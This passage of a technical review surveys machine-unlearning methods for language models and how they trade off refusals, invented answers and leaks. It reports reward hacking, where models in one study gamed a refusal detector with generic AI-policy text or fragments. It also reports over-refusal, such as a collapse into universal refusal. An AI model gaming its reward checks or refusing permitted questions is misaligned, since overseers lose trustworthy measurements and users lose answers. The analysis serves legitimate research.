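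The main text names layers 18 and 25 as the best places to intervene, but the published comparison covers layers 15, 18, 21 and 24. It also includes runs without RMU:

| Layer | After RMU: accuracy (%) | After RMU: declined (%) | After RMU: refusals that held (%) | Without RMU: accuracy (%) | Without RMU: declined (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 28.75 | 61.68 | 67.81 | 64.49 | 2.67 |
| 18 | 30.56 | 60.86 | 74.66 | 64.73 | 2.43 |
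| 21 | 31.11 | 51.11 | 62.61 | 64.65 | 2.43 |
| 24 | 30.48 | 43.30 | 57.64 | 64.41 | 1.69 |

Accuracy is the share of four-choice WMDP questions the model answered correctly, which was 64.70% before unlearning. Without RMU, ReVa barely changed accuracy or refusals. Gu and colleagues conclude that skipping RMU gives only superficial refusal, but their figures show hardly any refusal. ReVa may work better after RMU because RMU has already separated forget-set text from ordinary text inside the model. Without that separation, the retain term may keep the model's representations of both unchanged.

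The researchers seem to have picked layer 18 using the same questions on which they report its scores, which would inflate those scores slightly. With layer 15, the model declined slightly more questions in the first round but maintained fewer of its refusals.

After ReVa, the model usually admits ignorance in conversation but rarely does so on multiple-choice questions. With "I don't know" as a fifth option, it chose that answer on 7.18% of the questions, compared with 8.79% after RMU alone. Another table in the paper gives 3.18% for what appears to be the same model. If that figure is right, the model chose "I don't know" slightly less often than an irrelevant sentence in the same position (3.50%).

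The answer format may be responsible, since the standard prompt tells the model to respond with only a letter. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses WMDP to argue that this instruction suppresses refusal. It measures how closely a question's activations align with a refusal direction in Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. That direction is derived from a safety dataset, so the explanation may not fully apply to admissions of ignorance.

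ReVa also failed to refuse about 39% of the open questions even in the first round. The paper doesn't report how many of those replies were made up, as RMU models' answers tend to be. Refusals became less frequent over five rounds of reworded questions. Gu and colleagues tested one model on one benchmark, and did not study whether further training on the forgotten material would bring it back.

### Does a refusal vector mean "I don't know"?

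ReVa depends on the model having an internal state for ignorance that is distinct from its state for refusing harmful requests. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared the two kinds of refusal in six models, using 213 matched sets of four prompts. At every layer, the activations for the two kinds of declined prompt were less similar than those for their matched controls. This supports ReVa's use of unanswerable questions to build its vector.

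Even so, different kinds of refusal seem to share some internal features. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted directions for 11 groups of refusals and found that they differed. Refusals on safety or content-policy grounds were more like each other than like refusals over missing abilities or unclear requests. But steering a model along any of these directions led to the same trade-off, in which more refusals overall also meant more refusals of acceptable questions. The paper attributes this to a shared core of refusal features, with other features that shape the style of the reply.

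A developer can therefore choose how a model words a refusal more easily than which prompts it refuses. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that unlearning itself can make a model refuse harmless instructions. This happened when training steered activations on forget-set text along a refusal direction, while a random direction had only a marginal effect. The paper built the refusal direction by contrasting harmful prompts with harmless ones, so that direction probably encodes refusal on safety grounds.

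ReVa's steady score on general knowledge suggests that it avoided over-abstention on factual questions, but its instruction-following fell from 99.0% to 94.6%. None of the reported scores isolates harmless biology, where over-abstention is most likely because the questions resemble the forget set.

### Flattening the choice between answers

Sun and colleagues work on the model's answer probabilities. They call replacement training "obfuscation" because it only hides an old fact, such as the historian Wilhelm Wattenbach's birth in Rantzau, behind distracting ones.

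Their method, DF-MCQ, instead trains the model to have no preference among answers. For each person to forget, the model writes 20 passages about them, and a prompt turns these into 300 to 400 multiple-choice questions. Training then minimises:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathrm{KL}\big(P_\theta(c\mid X_i)\,\Vert\,\text{uniform}\big) + \sum_{j=1}^{M}\mathrm{KL}\big(P_\theta(c\mid X_j)\,\Vert\,P_{\text{original}}(c\mid X_j)\big)$$

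Here c stands for the option letters. The first sum covers questions about the forgotten person and trains the model to make every letter equally likely, so nobody has to mark the right answers. The second covers questions about 100 other celebrities and trains the model to keep its original preferences. No training example contains a refusal.

Sun and colleagues attribute the refusals that follow to the small number of possible answers. In an open question, the model can lose one answer and still give countless others, but in a multiple-choice question, the answer letters take almost all the probability, so flattening them leaves no letter more likely than the rest. They argue that the easiest way to flatten them is to drop the knowledge, after which a well-behaved chat model declines to answer.

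The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B on ten people from Wikipedia. The last two columns cover neighbouring facts, such as where Rantzau is. WHP+ is the form of replacement training they used for comparison.

| Model | Forget set: open questions declined (%) | Forget set: entropy over five options (nats) | Neighbours: ROUGE on open questions | Neighbours: multiple-choice accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
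| Before unlearning | 0.00 | 0.18 | 59.62 | 76.73 |
| WHP+ | 9.23 | 1.10 | 55.65 | 73.08 |
| DF-MCQ | 92.72 | 1.61 | 60.53 | 63.19 |

An entropy of 1.61 nats is the maximum for five options. On yes-or-no questions about true facts, which the training did not include, entropy rose from 0.09 to 0.65 (the maximum is 0.69). The method also worked on Qwen2.5 7B, which declined 88.17% of the open questions, although this required training more weights.

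After unlearning, WHP+ gave an average probability of 0.29 to the false option that had appeared in its training passages, up from 0.03 before. Anyone who shows the model a list of options therefore gets a clue about which falsehoods the developer used. DF-MCQ gave the false option 0.20, the same as the other options.

The 92.72% refusal rate is partly a result of tuning. After each pass over the training data, Sun and colleagues queried the model about the forgotten person and adjusted the learning rate so that it would answer that it had no information. The rate therefore shows that the procedure can produce refusals, but it is weaker evidence of how reliably flattening causes them.

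Their definition of unlearning also doesn't require complete indifference, because a model trained without the fact would still favor some answers over others. For instance, a German name makes a German birthplace more likely.

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions about neighbouring knowledge dropped by 13.5 points. A developer who tested only open questions would have missed this, because ROUGE on those rose slightly. Sun and colleagues attribute the drop to a mild shortcut, because the model trained only on multiple-choice questions.

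Some replies express more ignorance than the request called for. The model responded that it couldn't find any information on Wilhelm Wattenbach, which is true only if it has lost everything about him. Sun and colleagues concede that the boundary between obfuscation and unlearning isn't clear, since a model trained on enough conflicting falsehoods would eventually have no preference either.

### Shifting attention away from the facts

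In *Wisdom is Knowing What not to Say*, Tan, Qu and colleagues (2025) change how a model distributes its attention when it answers. A language model uses attention to draw information from earlier tokens, and the attention weights determine how much each token contributes. When a model recalls a memorised fact about an author's family, it gives high weight to words such as "father" and "hairdresser".

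Their method, Attention Shifting, first marks these fact-bearing tokens. In TOFU's tidy sentences they are mostly nouns, verbs and names. In messier text, the researchers hide one token at a time and measure how much the model's uncertainty changes. The method then calculates new target weights:

$$\hat a_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij}\,(1-\lambda m_j)}{\sum_{k} a_{ik}\,(1-\lambda m_k)}$$

The original attention weight from token i to token j is a_ij, m_j is 1 for a fact-bearing token and 0 otherwise, and λ is the suppression strength. Suppose a fact-bearing word has a weight of 0.60 and two neutral words have 0.30 and 0.10. With λ at 0.99, the value the researchers used, the weights become 0.01, 0.74 and 0.25.

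Training minimises a weighted sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AS}} = \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{suppress}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reinforce}}$$

The first term measures how far the model's attention on the forget set is from the suppressed targets, over all layers and attention heads. The second does the same on the retain set, where the targets give fact-bearing tokens slightly more weight than before. Training changes only small modules added to the model.

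When Tan and colleagues used their method to make Llama 2 7B forget five TOFU authors, the model's accuracy on the other authors rose from 0.70 to 0.76, and its accuracy on general knowledge fell from 0.83 to 0.80. Gradient ascent with ordinary training on retained data reached 0.68 and 0.67 respectively. The two methods produced about equal forgetting by ROUGE (0.16 and 0.15). Tan and colleagues also tested GPT-Neo models of up to 2.7 billion parameters on passages memorised in pretraining, and a 13-billion-parameter Llama on medical questions. Forgetting 10% of the medical data lowered the Llama model's ROUGE on the forgotten questions by 98.3% and its score on the rest by 0.2%.

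GPT-4 judged that none of the model's replies about forgotten authors contained a hallucination or reproduced the old facts, but the replies are less impressive than that result suggests. The model answered "Nobody knows" when asked where the author Evelyn Desmet was born and "blank" when asked about her genre. It answered a question about another author's themes with "nobody."

"Nobody knows" is a false statement about the world, since TOFU gives Desmet's birthplace as Brussels. Under the judge's instructions, a reply counts as a hallucination only if it contains coherent but wrong information, so an empty reply can't count as one. The method has no training signal for admitting ignorance, so these replies are probably a side effect. In the same experiments, models unlearned with gradient ascent and NPO also produced strings of "nobody" and "everybody".

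The zero also depends on almost complete suppression:

| Suppression strength λ | Fall in ROUGE on the forget set (%) | Hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 69.3 | 62 |
| 0.40 | 73.2 | 59 |
| 0.60 | 86.6 | 61 |
| 0.80 | 89.8 | 48 |
| 0.99 | 98.8 | 0 |

Tan and colleagues explain that weaker suppression leaves the model unfocused but with enough cues to build an answer. Marking fewer tokens has a similar effect. The hallucination rate was 26% when the method suppressed 40% of the tokens and zero when it suppressed 60%. With reworded or noisy questions, 5% to 7% of replies contained hallucinations even at full suppression strength.

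Attention Shifting scored 0.17 on forget quality, which compares a model with the retrained one. ULD, which subtracts the predictions of a small model trained on the forget set, scored highest, at 0.89. The model unlearned with ULD answered that Desmet was born in London. Tan and colleagues reasonably object that forget quality penalises a refusal or a minimal reply, because TOFU's retrained model invents answers too.

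The paper describes its method as behavioural suppression. Traces of the knowledge may remain in the model, and further training on the forgotten data could restore it.

### Training the loss and the admission separately

FASD, the method in *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning*, uses separate losses for forgetting and refusal. The forgetting loss is NPO applied only to the words that contain the fact, such as the name in "The person's name is Jasper Norwood".

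The second loss uses a frozen copy of the original model as a teacher. The teacher's prompt states that the information is unavailable. The model being trained generates replies and learns to match the teacher's word-by-word predictions on them. If a reply already contains the start of the forgotten name, the teacher tends to complete it, so FASD first removes the name from the teacher's predictions. For retained questions, a third loss uses the same frozen copy with the right answer in its prompt.

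On a benchmark of invented people with photographs, a judge rated replies about forgotten people on two scales. FASD scored 5.00 on both scales with two of the three models, and no other method scored above 3.04 with any model. Accuracy on retained multiple-choice questions rose slightly for both Qwen models.

The multiple-choice results on forgotten people are harder to accept as forgetting. After FASD, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model chose the right option 1.67% of the time, down from 49.17%. Random guessing would score that low only if each question had about 60 options. The model has evidently learned to avoid the right answer, so anyone who knows this can identify the answer from the option it avoids. The paper calls this outcome "reversible anti-knowledge" and warns against it in its first criterion. The 8-billion-parameter version's accuracy fell to 5.00% on the forget set but only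 from 60.83% to 40.00% on the benchmark's separate test set, even though the judge rated its refusals highly.

### Repairing honesty after the fact

Work on ordinary fine-tuning suggests that an unlearned model that invents answers could need only a small repair. In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on a question-answering dataset, after which it stopped saying when it couldn't answer. They then asked whether the model could no longer tell what it didn't know or had only stopped saying so.

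Shi and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to tell answerable from unanswerable questions using the model's activations. The probes still worked well after fine-tuning, even when trained on the original model and applied unchanged. Refusals also recovered substantially after only 60 training steps on examples of honest replies. The researchers conclude that the model keeps its self-knowledge but stops expressing it.

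Their repair, HCNR, looks for neurons that matter for honest replies and matter little for the new task. It ranks each neuron by:

$$r = s_{\text{honesty}}\,\log\frac{s_{\text{honesty}}}{s_{\text{task}}}$$

Each s is the neuron's average squared gradient, which measures how much the neuron affects the respective loss. HCNR resets the high-ranking neurons in the most altered layers to their values before fine-tuning, then adjusts them to fit the rest of the model. It needed 256 examples and about 4 minutes, and changed 20% of the weights.

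On five tests with unanswerable questions, the average F1 score, which combines the precision and recall of refusals, rose from 52 to 73. Accuracy on the new task barely changed (30.65% to 30.30%). F1 overstates the gain somewhat, because a model that refuses everything scores about 67 if half the questions are unanswerable. On FalseQA, a set of questions with false premises, F1 rose from 57 to 68, but the gap between refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable questions shrank from 23 points to 18, so some of the gain there came from refusing more questions of both kinds.

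ReVa's success fits the idea that a model's ability to express ignorance can fail on its own. The RMU model could still decline impossible questions, but forget-set questions didn't trigger that response until ReVa linked the two.

The finding may not fully apply to unlearning, which Shi and colleagues did not test. Their probes detect unanswerable questions, but the question about the author born in Kuwait City has an answer. A model that has lost his name might still represent him as familiar, and then it would guess. A developer could check by training a probe on facts the model did and didn't know before unlearning, then applying it to the forget set. If the probe marks the forgotten questions as unknown, training the model to say it doesn't know may be enough. If the probe marks them as known, the signal may be out of date or the knowledge may still be there, and only the tests for hidden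 knowledge can distinguish the two.

HCNR is risky after unlearning because it copies weights back from the original model, which still contains everything the developer removed. With a method such as RMU, which changes only a few layers, restoring the most altered weights could undo the forgetting. One possible safeguard is to treat forgetting as the task to protect in the ranking formula, so that HCNR skips the neurons that matter most for it. The developer would then need to rerun the full set of leak tests on the repaired model.

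## Learning when to refuse by reward, and checking answers at run time

Refusal training with fixed labels teaches the model particular replies, and the refusals then spread to questions it should answer. Reinforcement learning instead scores replies the model writes itself and trains it towards the high-scoring ones. Run-time checking leaves the original weights unchanged and inspects each reply before the user sees it.

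### Rewarding replies that avoid a list of names

Zaradoukas, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2026) introduce PURGE in *Reinforcement Unlearning via Group Relative Policy Optimization*. For each person to forget, they ask the model RWKU's refusal-training questions and give its answers to GPT-4, which lists names, titles and places that identify the person. They check the list by hand and keep the 50 most descriptive entries. During training, the model writes a group of answers to each question. An answer gets a reward of 1 if it contains nothing on the list and 0 otherwise.

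Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) then compares the answers within each group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma+\varepsilon}$$

Here r_i is the reward of answer i, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose the model writes eight answers about Stephen King's first novel, and seven of them name "Carrie". The mean reward is 0.125, so the answer that avoids the title gets about +2.6 and each of the others about −0.4. If all eight name "Carrie", every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

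PURGE does not reward correct answers to questions about neighbours. It protects them only by penalising the model for drifting from a reference copy. Zaradoukas and colleagues derive from this penalty that usefulness can fall by at most about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the penalty is computed on forget-set questions during training, so this limit applies to neighbours only if the model drifts no more on questions about them.

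In the PURGE paper's test on the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 Mini, the method lowered ROUGE from 0.52 to 0.42 on RWKU's plain forget questions and from 0.54 to 0.53 on neighbour questions. NPO lowered both scores further, to 0.26 on forget questions and 0.46 on neighbour questions. On TOFU, PURGE barely changed a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model, whose forget quality was about 10⁻¹⁹ after unlearning, compared with 10⁻²² before and 1 for the retrained model.

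The reward doesn't require a refusal, and none of the 12 published example replies is one. When asked for the title of Stephen King's first published novel, the model answered "The Sun Also Rises", which is by Ernest Hemingway. It gave the singer Marie Osmond's debut single as "Paper Rosie" instead of "Paper Roses", which shows that a small change is enough to get past a list of exact names. When asked which pen name the author of "The Stand" used, it answered "Stephen King", which reveals who wrote the book. Zaradoukas and colleagues measured forgetting, neighbouring knowledge and general ability, but not how often the model declined or invented an answer.

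Later papers criticise the reward for being too coarse. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026) notes that an all-or-nothing score doesn't show how close an answer came to passing. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) objects that a reward for the whole reply gives every token the same signal, whether or not that token carries the knowledge.

### Rewarding refusals and answers together

*RULE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) also rewards the model for answering. It first fine-tunes the model on refusals to a small part of the forget set, because reinforcement learning cannot reinforce refusals the model never produces. It then trains it with reinforcement learning on forget-set questions and boundary questions. GPT-4o mini writes the boundary questions by replacing the person to be forgotten with someone else, such as J.K. Rowling with Stephen King.

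A reply to a forget-set question earns half a point for matching a refusal template and half a point for naming the person. A reply to a boundary question earns half a point for not refusing and half a point for enough word overlap with the original model's answer. The table shows how both reward rules score possible replies, assuming PURGE's list contains "Carrie" but not King's own name.

| Question | Reply | PURGE reward | RULE reward |
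|---|---|---|---|
| King's first novel | "Carrie" | 0 | 0 |
| King's first novel | "Stephen King's first novel was Carrie" | 0 | 0.5 |
| King's first novel | "The Sun Also Rises" | 1 | 0 |
| King's first novel | "I can't help with that" | 1 | 0.5 |
| King's first novel | "I can't help with questions about Stephen King" | 1 | 1 |
| Rowling's first novel | The original model's answer | none | 1 |
| Rowling's first novel | A wrong title | none | 0.5 |
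| Rowling's first novel | A refusal | none | 0 |

RULE gives no reward for an invented title on a forget-set question, but a leak that mentions King gets the same reward as a refusal that doesn't mention him. Naming the person can also be a leak, because one type of RWKU prompt asks who wrote a particular book, and a refusal that names King answers it.

Zhang and colleagues tested RULE on Llama 3 8B with RWKU. The first two columns give ROUGE scores from 0 to 100. Naturalness is the average of an automatic judge's ratings of readability, helpfulness and truthfulness on forget-set questions.

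| Model | Forget set | Neighbours | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 76.9 | 87.6 | 70.6 |
| NPO | 40.3 | 75.1 | 34.0 |
| RULE, refusal fine-tuning only | 57.1 | 77.4 | 73.4 |
| RULE, both stages | 27.7 | 73.7 | 89.1 |
| RULE without refusal fine-tuning | 71.4 | 85.2 | 65.7 |
| RULE without boundary questions | 19.9 | 23.6 | 25.4 |

The boundary questions are essential. When the researchers replaced them with questions about another person from the benchmark, the model lost most of its answers about neighbours, which they call a collapse into universal refusal. Even with boundary questions, the neighbour score fell by 14 points, through refusals, wrong answers or both.

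The truthfulness rating on forget-set questions was 95.7 after RULE and 36.3 after NPO, which suggests that after RULE the model mostly declines to answer instead of making answers up. This evidence is indirect because the rating comes from a judge and isn't a count of refusals.

### How often reward-trained models refuse

*An Empirical Study of Reward Specification and Benchmark Reliability* comes closest to measuring refusal under PURGE's reward. It used GRPO to make Qwen2.5 models of four sizes forget ten famous people. One of its rewards uses PURGE's lists, and another has a language model judge whether the reply gives useful information on a broader topic without leaking. All the models in the table first had brief fine-tuning on such broader replies. A separate judge then labelled their replies to new questions about the forgotten people, and the table gives the median share over the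 ten people.

| Model size | List reward: declined or avoided (%) | List reward: leaked (%) | Judge reward: declined or avoided (%) | Judge reward: leaked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 98.3 | 2.5 | 70.8 | 0.8 |
| 1.5 billion | 99.2 | 0.8 | 60.8 | 3.3 |
| 3 billion | 73.3 | 32.5 | 82.5 | 1.7 |
| 7 billion | 18.3 | 50.0 | 77.5 | 1.7 |

With the list reward, the smallest models avoided nearly every question, while the largest leaked in half of its replies, so a developer can't predict a model's behaviour from the reward alone. The label "declined or avoided" also covers a change of subject, so the 77.5% for the model trained with the judge reward is not a rate of plain refusals. Nearly all of that model's replies gave useful information on the broader topic.

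Some models also learned to exploit the refusal detector. When the researchers penalised refusals, some models wrote standard text about AI policy, which the detector didn't count as refusing. When the researchers rewarded refusals, the largest model sometimes wrote short fragments related to the person, which the detector counted as refusals. Without the preliminary fine-tuning, the 7-billion-parameter model learned nothing about any of the ten people from the judge reward.

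These rates cover only questions about forgotten people. For neighbour questions, the study reports ROUGE, which fell by 0.06 to 0.13 in the 3-billion-parameter models.

Singh and colleagues counted false refusals for JensUn, their method of training a model to answer "No idea" without using rewards. They asked the model 400 retained questions in ten wordings each. Of the 4,000 replies, 3.4% were refusals and another 0.8% repeated refusal words without forming an answer. The combined rate was 0.5% for questions about space missions but 9.0% for questions close to the Cod Wars, the fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland, which were among the forgotten topics. The retained questions were also in the training data, so the model might refuse new ones more often. No similar count has been published for PURGE or RULE, so it is unknown whether rewards reduce false refusals compared with a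 well-chosen loss.

### Rewriting a draft against a list of exclusions

Kim and colleagues call their run-time system CURE, for corrective unlearning with retrieved exclusions. An exclusion is a stored fact that the system must not reveal, such as that Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father is a civil engineer. The system handles each question in four steps:

1. The original model drafts an answer.
2. A keyword search uses the question and the draft to find the most relevant exclusions.
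3. A small trained module, the corrector, compares the draft with those exclusions and estimates the probability of a leak.
4. If the probability exceeds a threshold, the corrector rewrites the draft. Otherwise the user gets the draft unchanged.

Searching with the draft answer helps with indirect questions. For example, a question about the father of a Taiwanese author known for leadership books doesn't name her, but the draft contains "civil engineer", which matches the exclusion. On such questions, CURE cut leakage by 69.2% relative to the original model, compared with 6.7% for RMU and 11.2% for ECO, a filter that inspects only the question.

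To train the corrector, the researchers pair each draft with exclusions that overlap with it and with others that don't, so the corrector has to check the draft against the list instead of flagging anything that looks private. A developer can handle a new deletion request by adding a fact to the list, without further training.

The threshold sets a trade-off between leaks and unnecessary rewrites. If the corrector wrongly flags a harmless draft, it may replace a correct answer with an invented one. The leakage rate does not count false alarms or invented answers as failures. A tester could measure false alarms by recording how often the corrector rewrites drafts about retained knowledge.

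### Regenerating an answer until a verifier accepts it

In *Inference-time Unlearning Using Conformal Prediction*, Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues (2026) use a second language model as a verifier. They instruct the answering model, a Gemma model of 12 or 27 billion parameters, not to reveal anything about a given person. The verifier, Gemini 3 Pro, scores each reply from 0 to 10 for how well it avoids the subject and explains the score. If the score is below a threshold, which was 9 in their coverage tests, the answering model tries again with its earlier replies and the verifier's comments in the prompt. If no reply reaches the threshold within the maximum number of attempts, the system returns the best one.

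Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a sample of past cases to set limits with a known success rate. Here it sets the maximum number of attempts. The researchers run the loop on m calibration questions, record how many attempts each one needs, and sort these counts. The limit is the count in position ⌈(m+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. If later questions come from the same distribution as the calibration questions, then:

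$$\mathbb{P}\big[V(y;x)\ge\lambda\big]\ge 1-\alpha$$

V(y; x) is the verifier's score for reply y to question x, and λ is the threshold. The coverage level 1 − α is the share of replies that should pass.

### What a 90% guarantee promises

Suppose α is 0.1 and the 19 calibration questions need these numbers of attempts:

1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9, 12, 21, 40

The position is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the limit is 21 attempts. Before anyone sees the counts, a new question is equally likely to rank in any of the 20 positions among the 19 calibration questions. It therefore has a 90% chance (18 in 20) of needing no more attempts than the question in position 18.

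That 90% is an average over questions. Suppose there are 1,000 new questions, 800 about obscure facts and 200 about famous ones. If the verifier accepts replies to 99% of the obscure questions and 54% of the famous ones, it accepts 792 + 108 = 900 replies, which is the promised 90%. But someone who asks about a famous fact has a 46% chance of getting a reply that the verifier rejected.

The 90% is also an average over possible sets of calibration questions. With only 19 questions, up to one set in twenty would give a limit whose true success rate is below about 77%. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues describe a stricter procedure whose guarantee holds with high probability for the set actually used, but it requires more attempts.

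In the paper's own tests, coverage fell short of the 90% target in 7 of 14 combinations of model and dataset. Most were close, but the larger Gemma model reached only 80.7% on WMDP's chemistry questions. Questions needed between 3 and 20 attempts on average, each with its own call to the verifier, so a busy service would need a lot of compute to use the method.

The guarantee covers only the verifier's approval, so an accepted reply can still be false or leak information. When asked when the first Harry Potter book appeared, Gemma 27B needed 21 attempts to give a reply the verifier accepted. That reply put the first instalment of a popular fantasy series in the second half of the 1990s, which is true and narrows the date to a few years.

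A verifier that makes mistakes weakens the guarantee to (1 − α)(1 − ε), where ε is the probability that it wrongly judges the final reply. If α and ε are both 0.1, the bound is 81%. The loop can make ε much larger than the verifier's ordinary error rate because it stops at the first reply the verifier accepts. If the model leaks on every attempt and the verifier independently misses 5% of leaks, the verifier has a 66% chance of accepting a leak within 21 attempts. The researchers tested random verifier errors and found coverage above the bound, but errors aren't random if the verifier consistently misses a particular kind of leak.

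The guarantee doesn't rule out invented answers either. The verifier is told to accept refusals, generic replies and changes of subject, and the top score requires only that the reply contain no accurate or strongly suggestive information about the person, so a confident falsehood could pass. On WMDP, where the model can't abstain, choosing a wrong letter counts as success.

Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues report scores on retained questions comparable to those of the unmodified model, but no rate of false refusals. They claim to reduce unlearning errors by up to 93%, but the baseline is the best existing methods in their abstract and the unmodified model in their conclusion. On RWKU, Gemini 3 Pro was the judge both in the loop and in the final evaluation, so the loop had already selected replies that it scored highly.

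The verifier also receives the true answer to each question for comparison. A benchmark supplies these answers, but a deployed service would need another source for new questions.

### Where the knowledge stays

Both run-time systems leave the facts to be forgotten in the weights, so they work only where the check runs. This may be enough for a chatbot that a company hosts itself, if the aim is to stop it from making statements about someone. The company can correct a mistake by changing the list or the instructions, and retained knowledge in the weights is unharmed. The original model's confidence doesn't change, so earlier calibration measurements still apply to drafts that CURE passes unaltered.

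The run-time check offers no protection if the model's weights are published or stolen, because anyone who has them can run the model without the check. This matters most for hazardous knowledge.

Run-time checking also can't meet the retraining standard, because the training documents still influence the weights. Requests to erase personal data raise another problem, because the exclusion list stores in readable form the facts that the person wanted deleted.

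Reward training changes the weights, but that doesn't prove the knowledge is gone. Zaradoukas and colleagues acknowledge that PURGE's reward works on surface wording and the knowledge may only have become harder to retrieve. A developer who publishes a reward-trained model therefore has to run the same tests for hidden knowledge as after refusal training.
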